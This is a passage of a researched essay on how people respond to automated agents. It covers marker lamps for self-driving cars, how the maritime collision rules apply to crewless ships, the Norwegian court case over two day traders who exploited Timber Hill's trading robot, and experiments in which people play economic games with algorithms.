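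The wording of the car's message can reduce this risk. "I'm giving way" describes only the car and leaves the pedestrian to decide, whereas "you may cross" also implies that it's safe to walk in front of traffic the car doesn't control. According to Large and colleagues, most researchers favour the first kind of message. Similarly, under the British Highway Code, drivers should not wave pedestrians across at a zebra crossing.

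### The dispute over labelling

Robotaxis with large roof sensors are already easy to recognise, so a marker lamp would add little. It would matter more on a private car that drives itself only some of the time, with someone in the driver's seat. The German motoring club ADAC (2025) wants such cars to carry lamps visible from all sides. Where a road narrows, for example, the person in the driver's seat might wave an oncoming driver through, but the wave doesn't affect what the car does. A lamp would warn the oncoming driver not to rely on gestures.

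According to a September 2026 proposal summarised in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, lamps would also help police enforce traffic law, help emergency vehicles get through, and make self-driving cars more acceptable to the public.

In a Chinese survey of 4,865 people, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in November 2026, 83.6% supported marker lamps to identify self-driving vehicles, but only 26.1% would accept a higher price for the vehicle.

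In April 2026 OICA, the international association of carmakers, told the United Nations' working party on vehicle lighting that it did not want the lamps to become mandatory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA pointed out in its paper that nobody has demonstrated an overall safety benefit in real traffic, and warned that people could attack marked vehicles in public or steal their cargo. Thieves who see a lamp on a lorry could work out that it will stop for anyone who stands in its way. OICA also mentioned risks to children and the possibility of fake lamps.

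Some evidence supports the fear that pedestrians will bully driverless cars. A lamp marking a car as driverless would let the pedestrians Millard-Ball describes pick out the cars that are sure to stop. Large and colleagues cite other hidden-driver studies in which some pedestrians behaved aggressively towards the car or played with it to test its sensors.

But the Chinese survey suggests that many people would keep their distance. In it, 64% of drivers said they would change lanes to get away from a self-driving vehicle, 78% of cyclists said they would slow down, and 72% of pedestrians reported hesitating when they saw one. These answers don't rule out bullying, since people may be reluctant to admit to it in a questionnaire. If the answers are accurate, marking cars could also disrupt traffic by causing needless lane changes and hesitation.

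The Delft experiment suggests that the effect of a lamp will depend on how the marked cars drive. If they drive assertively, as Waymo has tried to make its cars do, people who recognise them may leave them more room. A company whose cars always give way has more reason to worry about a lamp. But because all makers would use the same colour of lamp, people might expect one company's cars to behave like another's.

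### The rules in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor the UN had finished its rules on marker lamps. On 23 October, NHTSA announced a proposal that would allow the lamps but not require them. They could be lit only when nobody in the car is expected to watch the road (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). A car with the lamps would need between four and eight, all steady and at least 15 inches above the ground (EconoTimes, *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*, 2026). The public had until 25 November to comment (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*, 2026).

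US law doesn't ban the lamps outright. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith quotes the federal lighting standard, which forbids an additional lamp if it "impairs the effectiveness" of the required ones.

The UN is drafting a common technical standard for the lamps that would let each country decide whether cars use them. Under one version, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. The drafts differ on whether cars must have the lamps. GTB's June specification, *ADS marker lamps* (2026), made them mandatory at the front and rear, while a later draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs covers only vehicles whose makers choose to fit them. It is also unsettled whether the lamps would conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, according to the *Status Report*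 of TF AVSR, the UN task force drafting the rules.

Governments disagree about the details. Japan wants the UN to finish the regulation without delay. TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) records that France and Japan supported lamps visible to pedestrians and other road users from every side. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the colour turquoise.

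Some carmakers have started using turquoise anyway. Smith reports that Mercedes uses turquoise lights to show that automated driving is on, and that at least one Chinese company has similar lamps on its robotaxis. But in a Chinese shopping mall he also saw turquoise lamps on new cars that can only assist a human driver. If such cars become common, a police officer who sees someone asleep behind a turquoise light won't know whether that person is supposed to be driving.

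## Crewless ships under the collision rules

Regulators are still deciding what a self-driving car should show the people around it, but ships already have comparable rules. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) set out which of two ships should give way and require that ship's crew to do so clearly enough for the other crew to notice.

Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, traces these rules to the early steamships. In 1840 Trinity House, a maritime authority in London, drew up a rule that steamships meeting in a narrow channel should pass on the port (left) side. Another required steamships on crossing courses to turn to starboard (right). An Act of 1846 combined the two. The opposite choice would have worked about as well if everyone had made it, as with driving on the right.

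### Clear turns and steady courses

Under Rule 15, when two engine-driven ships are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way. It should avoid crossing ahead of the other if it can. Rule 16 requires the crew of the ship giving way to take "early and substantial" action.

Under Rule 8, any change of course or speed made to avoid a collision must, if circumstances allow, be large enough to be "readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar", and crews should avoid a succession of small changes. Like the robot arm's exaggerated reach, a large change makes the ship's action legible, and how large it must be depends on what the other crew can notice. A computer may be able to measure a one-degree turn from miles away, but an officer looking out of a window may not notice it. Crews can also announce a turn by whistle. In MarineLink's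 example, one short blast means "I am altering my course to starboard."

Rule 17 requires the other ship, which sailors call the stand-on ship, to keep its course and speed so that the crew giving way can predict its movements and plan around them. The stand-on crew may act once it's apparent that the ship giving way isn't taking proper action. In doing so, they should if possible avoid turning to port for a ship on their port side, since that ship may be turning to starboard at the same moment. Once the ships are so close that the ship giving way can't prevent a collision alone, the stand-on crew must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

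Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse a crew for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and crews may have to depart from those rules to avoid immediate danger. Porathe points out that Rule 2 does not specify, in miles or minutes, when a crew should stop following the other rules and do whatever prevents a collision. It also does not define the ordinary practice of seamen.

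That practice can contradict the written rules. An officer on the *Stena Carisma*, a ferry that crossed between Sweden and Denmark at more than 30 knots, told Porathe, "We always keep out of the way of everything that moves". The ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør mostly do the same. A crewless ship that followed only the written rules might start to give way to such a ferry just as the ferry's officer, following local custom, started to give way to it.

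### One turn or six

An example shows why Rule 8 discourages small changes. Ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, both at 15 knots (a quarter of a nautical mile per minute). Each is 6 miles from the point where their courses cross, so they are 8.5 miles apart and will collide in 24 minutes. B is on A's starboard side, so A must give way.

If A turns 30 degrees to starboard at once and holds the new course, it passes behind B at a distance of 2.2 miles. If it makes six turns of 5 degrees, three minutes apart, it ends up on the same course but passes at only 1.4 miles. The Nautical Institute's general guideline, which Porathe quotes, is to stay 2 miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile apart in restricted waters, so only the single turn meets the guideline for the open sea.

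The table shows what B's officers could learn from their radar. The bearing is the direction in which they see A. If it stays constant while the distance shrinks, the ships are on course to collide. The predicted passing distance assumes that both ships hold the course and speed they have at that moment, just after any turn.

| Minutes since first turn | Change in bearing, one turn | Change in bearing, six turns | Predicted passing distance, one turn (miles) | Predicted passing distance, six turns (miles) |
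|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.7° | 0.4° | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6.4° | 1.4° | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 12° | 3.4° | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 21° | 7.7° | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 37° | 17° | 2.2 | 1.4 |

These figures leave out the time a ship takes to turn and the time a radar takes to work out the ship's new course, but the difference is still large. Six minutes after the single turn, A's bearing has changed by more than 6 degrees and the ships are still 6 miles apart. With the six small turns, the same change takes just over 11 minutes, and by then the ships are about 4 miles apart.

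Each small turn is also hard to notice. Because the ships have the same speed, A's path across B's radar screen swings by only half the angle of A's turn. A 5-degree turn therefore changes the path by 2.5 degrees, which an officer could easily mistake for a radar tracking error. A small turn is not much easier to see from the window. If A is 200 metres long, B's officers at first see the equivalent of 141 metres of its side. They see 129 metres after a 5-degree turn, but only 52 after a 30-degree turn.

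An officer who misses the small turns may cancel their effect. Suppose nine minutes after the first turn, B's officer decides that A intends to cross ahead, and halves B's speed to let it through. If A keeps making its small turns, the ships pass half a mile apart instead of 1.4 miles. A large ship loses speed slowly, so the real distance would be somewhere in between, but slowing down to help would still have made the encounter more dangerous.

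Porathe recounts a collision in the English Channel between the ferry *St. Germain*, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, and a bulk carrier heading north-east towards the North Sea. The bulk carrier's pilot recognised the ferry on radar and wrongly assumed that it would cross ahead of him on its usual route, so he began to give way with a series of small turns to starboard. But the ferry's captain was turning slowly to port, because he meant to go south-west first and cross the shipping lanes at a clearer spot. Both ships kept turning until they collided.

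The pilot had relied on precedent, as Lewis's drivers do, but the captain had a sensible reason to depart from it. A crewless ship could find such reasons more often than a captain does.

### Efficient courses that puzzle a crew

For two ships at the same speed on course to collide, the distance at which they pass after one of them turns away is

passing distance = distance apart now × sin(half the angle of the turn)

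If ship A turns 30 degrees when it is 8.5 miles from ship B, the ships will pass 2.2 miles apart. Three hours before the collision, when they would be 64 miles apart, a turn of only 4 degrees would give the same passing distance. If A later returned to its original line at the same angle, the early turn would add about 0.2 miles to its voyage, compared with 1.3 miles for the late one. Software designed to save fuel would choose the early turn, which would also be safe.

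Porathe expects that artificial intelligence could track ships over very long distances and predict a dangerous encounter several hours before a human navigator would. He worries that its manoeuvres might then make no sense to officers on nearby ships. In the example, A's turn is most likely to confuse the officers of a third ship a few miles away, who see A change course in open water for no visible reason. They might think that A is avoiding them, or that it has begun a larger turn. B is too far away for its officers to be puzzled. In busy waters, a program that kept adjusting its course to distant traffic could also make the succession of small changes that Rule 8 discourages.

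The argument is hypothetical, and Porathe cites no case of a crew misreading a crewless ship. But the problem could arise even if the software made no mistake, because the computer has information that the officers lack. Better sensors and longer forecasts could therefore make it worse.

One of his remedies is for software to navigate as a person would, even when it could find a more efficient course. *Programming “The ordinary practice of seamen” into the AI-navigator* (2022) makes the same recommendation, so that a bridge officer can "read" the ship's actions, and accepts that clarity may conflict with taking the shortest route and saving fuel. In the crossing example, the late, obvious turn would add about a mile to the ship's route.

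The other remedies give crews more information:

- **Routes.** Each ship would broadcast the next points on its planned route, and others would see them on their charts. *St. Germain*'s planned detour would then have appeared on the bulk carrier's screen.
- **Awareness.** A live online chart would show which vessels the crewless ship had detected, so that others could check whether it had noticed them.
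- **Identity.** A ship steering itself would show a purple light at the masthead after dark. It would also carry an "A" beside its symbol in the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio.

Sharing routes has the best evidence behind it. In a 2014 study, 11 professionals, including bridge officers, pilots and harbour masters, tried it in a simulation of the busy Humber Estuary in England. Porathe reports that their feedback was positive overall, which shows that experienced people found it useful, but not that it prevents collisions. *Safety of autonomous shipping* (2019) adds that ships could use shared routes to avoid getting close enough for the COLREGs to apply.

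However, many small boats have no screen to show a shared route. Porathe wrote with the *Yara Birkeland* in mind, a Norwegian container ship designed to sail without a crew through narrow waters full of gas carriers, leisure boats and kayaks. A kayaker there has to judge the ship mainly by how it moves, so a clear turn would be more useful than a broadcast route.

Crews could also use the purple light to identify ships they could take advantage of, a drawback familiar from the dispute over marking cars. Rule 17 eventually obliges the stand-on ship to act if the other does not. A crew that should give way could save fuel by doing nothing if it trusted a crewless stand-on ship always to act in time. The temptation is probably weaker than on the road, since a collision at sea can destroy a ship and a court may later examine what each crew did.

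### Putting numbers in the rules

Programmers can't write "early and substantial" into software without choosing a number of minutes and degrees. The case for putting those numbers into the COLREGs is that each company will otherwise choose its own. Crews would then have to learn how each company's ships behave, as drivers had to with Waymo's and Lyft's cars. Fixed numbers would also give inspectors something to test.

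In simulations in Sweden, Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023), in *COLREG 2*, tested two collision-avoidance programs, one from the marine technology company Wärtsilä and one from SEAMADE. They varied the size of the zone that each ship tried to keep clear around itself and how long before the closest approach it started to act. The ships acted differently under different settings, and the researchers concluded that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic.

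They tested times of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes before the closest approach. In the crossing of ships A and B, a 30-degree turn at those times would leave 1.6, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.3 miles between them. A company could describe any of these settings as following the rules, at least until a court decided what "early" meant, but an officer on B would see A behave very differently under each one.

Weber and colleagues also compared the programs' tracks with those of people who had handled similar situations in an earlier project, and found the human tracks more "orderly". They discuss the programs' lack of memory as a separate problem. A program that works out its course from scratch at every step can abandon a manoeuvre halfway through because the turn has already reduced the danger, and this would look like a change of mind to another ship's crew.

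Some missing definitions affect which rules apply. Under Rule 19, when ships can't see each other in or near restricted visibility, neither is the stand-on ship and both must take care to avoid a collision. But the rules give no distance at which visibility becomes "restricted". A crewless ship with infrared cameras might detect another ship through fog and treat it as being in sight. Its software would then hold a steady course under Rule 17 and leave the other ship to give way. The other ship's crew, unable to see anything, would expect both ships to act. According to MarineLink, courts have held that only the human eye, not radar, can establish that a ship is in sight. It is unclear whether an infrared camera would count.

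Porathe nevertheless opposes putting numbers into the rules. A text that tried to cover every situation would be extremely long and still miss some. Two miles is reasonable in the open ocean but often impossible off Skagen in Denmark or in the Strait of Malacca, where avoiding one ship can create a conflict with the next. Ships and training also change, and courts need general terms such as "negligence" to judge what a crew did. He wants the numbers in the software instead, and suggests deriving them from AIS records of how ships behave in each area.

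The two positions are closer than they appear. Weber and colleagues praise the COLREGs for their flexibility, but want all autonomous ships to follow a common set of algorithms that reflects how professional sailors would act. This would leave the rules unchanged but stop each company from choosing its own meaning of "early". But a single standard would have to suit very different waters, while settings learned separately for each area could surprise a crew that has just arrived from elsewhere.

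### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships that sail autonomously or under remote control. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is voluntary and uses "should" throughout. It covers cargo ships and exempts warships. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, although the IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller cargo ships where practicable.

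The code leaves the existing collision rules in place. Autonomous ships should comply with the COLREGs and have no privilege over conventional ships, so a crew doesn't have to give way to a ship just because it has nobody on board. Decisions to change course or speed should be timely, be based on an assessment of the risk, and not create another intolerable danger. IMO gives no distances, times or angles, so "early and substantial" is as open to interpretation as before. The code also adds no duty to manoeuvre as a human navigator would, beyond what Rule 8 already requires.

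It is much more specific about human responsibility. Every ship should have a human master, who is responsible for its safety however it is steered. The master may work from a remote operations centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. The master should always be able to intervene, and the controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

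Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the code, which defines autonomous systems as able to act without human intervention but requires human oversight of them. She worked from a draft, but the adopted text keeps both provisions. In practice they can be compatible, since a system can steer by itself while someone watches. But that person might not notice a problem in time. In the crossing example, someone on shore who saw nothing wrong with six small turns would have no reason to override them, even if the turns were confusing B's officers.

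None of Porathe's proposals for informing other crews became a requirement. The code does not call for a special light, mark or AIS signal to identify a ship that is steering itself, or for a broadcast of its planned route. It does call for software to be transparent and explainable, but to the "relevant personnel", who need to understand how the technology works. Officers on other ships may get some help by radio, because a remote control station should be able to monitor a ship's communications and reply through the ship. They would still have to realise that something was wrong and call in time.

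There is little evidence yet on how crews respond to autonomous ships. Weber and colleagues compared human crews with software but did not put them in the same traffic, and recommended a study that does. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) mentions recent Japanese trials in the MEGURI 2040 project, with four vessels and two remote operations centres, but gives no results on how other crews understood the ships' movements.

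The IMO plans to collect such experience before it makes the code binding. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026, and in December the committee was due to start designing an "experience-building phase". The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Older articles give earlier dates because the schedule has slipped. Haynes Boone's *New roadmap from IMO for maritime autonomous surface ships* (2024) describes a previous plan to adopt the code in 2024 and make it binding by 2028.

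The new dates may slip as well. According to the committee's report, several delegations called them unrealistic and suggested that the binding code take effect in 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

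## Two Norwegian day traders and a trading robot

Two crews on crossing courses both want to avoid a collision, so each has a reason to make its ship's movements clear. On a stock exchange, a trader can lose money to anyone who can predict their next price.

In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders, who buy and sell shares within the same day, separately worked out how a trading robot responded to trades. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They didn't know each other. Larsen told a newspaper that anyone could spot the pattern after a few trades against the robot, Information Age reported in 2010.

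By then an Oslo court had convicted both men of market manipulation and given them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the prosecutors took the case to Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, which ruled on 2 May 2012.

### Three phases

The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a brokerage that specialised in automated trading. It worked as a market maker, which means it offered both to buy and to sell a share for most of the day. It sold at a slightly higher price than it bought, and Timber Hill earned the difference, called the spread. The robot raised both prices whenever someone bought from it and lowered them whenever someone sold to it, however few shares changed hands.

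The men used this by first buying a fairly large block of shares at the robot's selling price. Then they made a series of much smaller purchases, each of which pushed the robot's prices up again. When its buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it.

In the following invented example, the robot trades up to 1,000 shares at a time and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade.

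| Phase | What the trader does | Price per share (kroner) | Robot then buys at | Robot then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 99.00 | 100.00 |
| 1 | Buys 1,000 shares | 100.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| 2 | Buys 10 shares, six times | 100.50, rising to 103.00 | 102.50 | 103.50 |
| 3 | Sells 1,000 shares | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| 3 | Sells the other 60 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner and receives 108,620, a profit of 2,515 before commission. Nearly all of the profit comes from the first 1,000 shares. Selling those shares right after the first phase would have lost 500 kroner, so the profit depends on the six tiny purchases that followed. If the robot had instead moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, the six purchases would have raised prices by only 0.03 kroner, and the trader would have lost about 560 kroner.

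The men also did the reverse. They sold a block of shares, pushed the price down with small sales and bought the shares back more cheaply. Both versions worked only in shares that few other people were trading, because anyone else's order could disrupt the pattern. The men usually had to finish within minutes, and they sometimes lost money.

Prosecutors charged one man with 42 instances, starting in November 2007, and the other with 30, starting in January 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, an average of about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner per instance. The trading set off automatic alarms at the Oslo exchange several times. On 14 March 2008, the price of one of the shares swung so much that the exchange's head of surveillance halted trading in it.

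### Why the majority acquitted

Norwegian law, following an EU directive, banned transactions likely to give false or misleading signals about a share's supply, demand or price. It also banned transactions that secured an abnormal or artificial price. The majority and the minority agreed that the men's trading fell within the wording of both bans.

Justice Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that much ordinary trading aims to profit from short-term price swings, but these men had made their small purchases to create the swing. The resulting price was artificial because it came from the robot's automatic response and not from ordinary supply and demand. The price lasted only minutes, but that didn't help the men. In a 2011 case where a trader had held a price down for one second, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an artificial price need not last for any particular time.

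Two court-appointed experts doubted that the trades had misled anyone. They reasoned that a buyer who wanted the shares would have taken everything on offer at the lower price before paying a higher one. A rational trader who saw the pattern repeated would therefore have understood it. Webster answered that recognizing the pattern took a trained eye. Other traders could see that the orders came through the same broker, but not that one person was behind them all.

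She still voted to acquit, relying on an unwritten exception for conduct that a criminal law's wording covers but that legislators did not mean to punish. The ban on misleading signals was so broad that it needed such an exception. For example, an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to keep the price from rising also misleads the market about demand, and nobody thinks this should be a crime.

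The men clearly intended to manipulate the price and had no respectable purpose, which counted against them. In their favour, Webster noted that they had traded openly and given no false information. The experts and many others in the market considered such trading acceptable. The men were small traders who had done little harm, and Timber Hill had since stopped its robot from moving its prices after every trade, which made the market more efficient.

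Finally, Webster argued that a firm programming a trading robot may sensibly accept that rivals will profit from its pattern, because a more sophisticated program could cost more than the losses. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern that a firm had programmed in advance. She reached her conclusion with doubt ("under tvil").

Webster described a choice that a firm could reasonably make, but did not find that Timber Hill had knowingly made it. The company later changed the robot, which suggests that it did not consider the losses worth accepting once it understood them.

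Webster also used the small purchases in two ways that are hard to reconcile. When deciding whether the ban applied, she wrote that the activity could have led others to think there was special interest in the shares. But to explain the acquittal, she relied on the experts' view that the men had not misled other traders, because they mostly bought less than the robot was offering.

### The dissent

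Justice Tønder agreed that the ban covered the trading but would have convicted both men. He argued that the Norwegian ban was part of a common European system, and that an unwritten exception should not give investors less protection in Norway than elsewhere. The written exception required a legitimate reason and a practice that the financial regulator had accepted. The regulator had not accepted this practice, and Tønder saw no legitimate reason for it. The men had created artificial prices only to make money from them, while the earlier examples of lawful influence on prices, such as stabilising a price after a share issue, all had some other purpose.

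He rejected the defence that they had exposed a weakness in the robot. They had exploited the weakness for months, until the authorities caught them. If they had wanted to expose it, they could have told the regulator and asked for permission to continue.

The defence also argued that the men had merely taken advantage of a bad trader, which is legal. Tønder thought the comparison failed because a person who traded like the robot would soon notice the constant losses and stop, while the robot would continue until the people responsible for it discovered the fault. But his main concern was that the men had repeatedly created false prices in the market, regardless of what had made them possible.

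Tønder gave little weight to the lack of proven losses for anyone but Timber Hill. Such losses would be hard to establish, and the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times. Price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products. Tønder did not think the small scale of the men's trading excused them, because they traded commercially and had used the method dozens of times. He doubted that "full openness" aptly described their conduct. He also found it unclear whether the professionals who accepted that conduct were judging the method itself or only the limited harm it had done in this case.

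Justice Tjomsland sided with Tønder, while Justices Endresen and Falkanger joined Webster, so the men won three to two. Norwegian traders had come to see them as Robin Hood figures, according to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

### What the pattern cost

Timber Hill was on the other side of nearly all the charged trades, so most of the two men's combined gain of 399,442 kroner came at its expense. The judgment doesn't give the robot's earnings from everyone else, so it's unclear whether this loss was large by comparison. In the invented example, the robot earns one krone on each share it buys from one ordinary customer and sells to another at unchanged prices. It would have to do this with 2,515 shares to make up for one run of the trick, which could take a long time in a share that hardly anyone trades.

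The flaw was easier to fix than the one that lets drivers cut in on robotaxis, because a trading robot can ignore a purchase of ten shares without endangering anybody, while a robotaxi has to brake. The robot can still post its prices publicly, as long as rivals can't move them cheaply.

Veiga and Vorsatz (2009) reversed the roles in a laboratory experiment, in which a robot tried a similar trick on people. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a survey of such experiments by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, describes how the robot bought 10 of the 24 shares in a market of 12 people, outbidding the best offer each time to push the price up, and then sold them. It usually lost money. This gives some support to Tønder's claim that people don't keep falling for such a pattern. However, the robot wasn't designed to make a profit, and a modified robot had a positive average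 payoff in a follow-up with a different market.

Human traders can also lose money on standing offers because they are slow to change them. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) ran markets in which public news changed an asset's value partway through trading. One trader had more money and more of the asset than the others. In some markets this trader was a person, in others a robot that posted offers, and in others a robot that accepted existing offers.

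| Large trader | Share of possible gains from trade achieved | Effect on the average human trader's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 35% | |
| Robot that posts offers | 60% | None |
| Robot that accepts offers | 43% | Lower |

The difference between 43% and 35% was not statistically significant. The accepting robot profited by taking people's outdated offers before anyone could react to the news. Its payoff was 49% higher than the posting robot's. But the posting robot also did well, and it captured almost all of the additional gains it made possible. So posting visible offers doesn't have to make a robot easy to exploit if it updates them in response to real information. Timber Hill's robot also updated its offers quickly, but in response to trades that contained hardly any information.

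A trading robot can sometimes lose money by reacting too readily. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Gjerstad (2007) in which programs that waited longer before making new offers earned more than impatient ones, whose frequent offers moved the price against them. Both kinds earned more on average than the human traders. In a later experiment by Peng and colleagues (2020), however, people did better than fast programs in all but one type of market, so speed alone is not a reliable advantage.

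### A robot whose rivals earn more

Predictability can also help a robot's owner if it leads rivals to keep their prices high. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, tested this with 309 people in markets of three firms. Each round, every firm chose a high or a low price. Each firm earned 800 points if all three chose the high price and 480 if all three chose the low one. A firm that undercut both others earned 1,440, while two firms that undercut the third earned 720 each. Any firm that charged the high price while a rival charged the low one earned nothing.

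In half of the sessions, an algorithm set the price for one firm, and a participant who made no decisions received that firm's earnings. The algorithm always started with the high price. After that, it chose the high price every time if both rivals had just done so, half the time if one had, and never if neither had. Some participants knew whether their market had an algorithm, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. None knew what rule it followed. Each participant played three games of at least 20 rounds.

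The table shows how often firms chose the high price in the third game, leaving out the opening and closing rounds.

| | Three people | Two people and the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew which it was | 28% | 38% |
| Participants did not know | 22% | 51% |

Over all three games, the algorithm made high prices significantly more common when participants didn't know whether it was there. When they did know, the effect was too small to be statistically significant. But the difference between the two conditions wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure undoes the effect.

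Everyone earned more on average in markets with an algorithm, but the firm that used it earned significantly less than its rivals. One reason is probably that the algorithm started with the high price, and a firm that starts high earns nothing if anyone undercuts it. In all-human markets where participants were uncertain, people started high only 33% of the time in the first game and 45% in the third. After one rival had undercut it, the algorithm also chose the high price again half the time, compared with 26% for people in the same position.

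Rivals didn't know the algorithm's rule, but they could still profit from how generous it was. A rival who did know the rule could plan around it. Normann and Sternberg consider a firm that undercuts two others, one of which responds by charging the low price from then on. They calculate that the undercutter earns 480 in the next round if the third firm responds the same way, but can expect 600 if the third firm uses the algorithm. Each firm would therefore do best if a rival adopted the algorithm first.

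People also misjudged what a machine would do. At the end, Normann and Sternberg paid the uncertain participants for accurate guesses about whether they had played with an algorithm. Those who had played only with people put the chance at 58% on average, and those who had played with the algorithm put it at 46%. They seem to have taken failed cooperation as a sign of a machine, although the algorithm was more cooperative than most people.

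Later experiments used algorithms that learn their own pricing strategies. Werner (2025) found that prices in two-firm markets tended to rise with the number of algorithms. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let people either set prices themselves or use an algorithm that keeps prices higher than people do when it plays against itself. Between 45% and 86% delegated, and more did so when they could override the algorithm. Yet prices ended up lower than when two people competed, so an algorithm that colludes well with copies of itself won't necessarily keep prices high among people.

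### Traders who expect an algorithm

People can trade differently when they know an algorithm might be present, even if there isn't one. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) studied markets of six people trading an asset that tends to produce bubbles, in which prices rise far above what the asset will pay out. All the traders were human, but some were told that their market might include an algorithm, and others that it did not. Bubbles were clearly smaller when people expected an algorithm.

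Other experiments have not found the same benefit. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) made a similar comparison in markets for two related assets, where Bao and colleagues report that the announcement did not affect prices. Jacob Leal and Hanaki (2018), in *Algorithmic Trading, What if It is Just an Illusion?*, told some participants that they might meet a market-making robot and others that they might meet one designed to take advantage of people. Both groups forecast higher prices at first and waited longer to place their first orders. Bao and colleagues say this study found no effect on prices, but also report that prices were further from the asset's value after either announcement.

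The studies may disagree partly because their participants had different ideas of what the algorithm would do. Farjam and Kirchkamp asked early participants to describe an algorithm and showed later ones a word cloud of the descriptions. Angerer and colleagues announced an algorithm without describing its strategy, which gave traders little to adapt to.

A hidden algorithm can make a market work less well. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) with a robot that profited from inconsistent prices. When participants weren't told about the robot, prices were further from the assets' true values than in a market without it. When participants knew about it, they traded more cautiously and prices came closer to those values. This experiment supports disclosure better than the bubble experiments do, because the robot was really there and the researchers changed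 only what people knew.

Two papers from 2026 study markets in which every trader is a language model. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* repeats classic market experiments with models in place of the human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* fills markets with 20 copies of one model, or 12 copies each of two, and doesn't tell them who their counterparties are. These experiments can show how the models trade with each other, but not whether a person could learn to exploit one, as Larsen and Veiby did with a much simpler program.

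### Flags that other traders don't see

The two Norwegians guessed from the price changes that they were dealing with a computer. After their first purchase, they received confirmation that the other party was Timber Hill, and only then began the small purchases.

Since 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, has required exchanges to be able to identify orders generated by algorithms, using flags that their members attach. An exchange must also be able to tell which algorithm generated an order and who initiated it, and must give regulators this information on request. This duty does not require the exchange to show the flag to the trader on the other side.

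A flag visible to everyone would help people find robots to exploit, much as a lamp on a self-driving car could. It would have made little difference to Larsen and Veiby, who needed to know how the robot responded and could find out with a few trades. A flag visible only to the exchange could help the robot's owner more. When the alarms went off in Oslo, it would have shown staff that the same algorithm was on the losing side each time, and they could have told Timber Hill before the losses grew.

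Bao and colleagues would go further and have traders register each algorithm's code with the market regulator, along with a description in words. The regulator could then test the algorithm and decide whether to approve it. The proposal's main aim is to keep out robots that distort prices, but testing Timber Hill's robot with a series of tiny purchases would also have exposed its flaw.

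## Games of cooperation with a partner said to be a bot

Drivers and traders may treat a machine differently from a person because they know it is a machine, or because it acts differently. In a laboratory game, researchers can separate these causes by keeping the partner the same and changing only what they tell players about it.

Many such experiments use a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, describe a version with these payoffs, player A's first:

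| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two selfish players who meet once get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. If the game is repeated, a player who defects against a cooperating partner still gains 2 points in that round, but loses 2 points in every later round if the partner defects from then on.

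### How S++ plays

Crandall and colleagues ran 25 algorithms against each other in a wide range of two-player games. One of them, S++, did consistently well and often settled into cooperation within a few rounds, fast enough for playing with people.

S++ chooses from a set of simpler strategies. Some offer the partner a deal, such as both cooperating every round, and punish a partner who breaks it. Others keep to the deal without punishing, play safe, or learn the most profitable response to the partner's behaviour. To choose among them, S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It picks a strategy that could reach this level, follows it for m rounds, and then adjusts the level towards what it earned:

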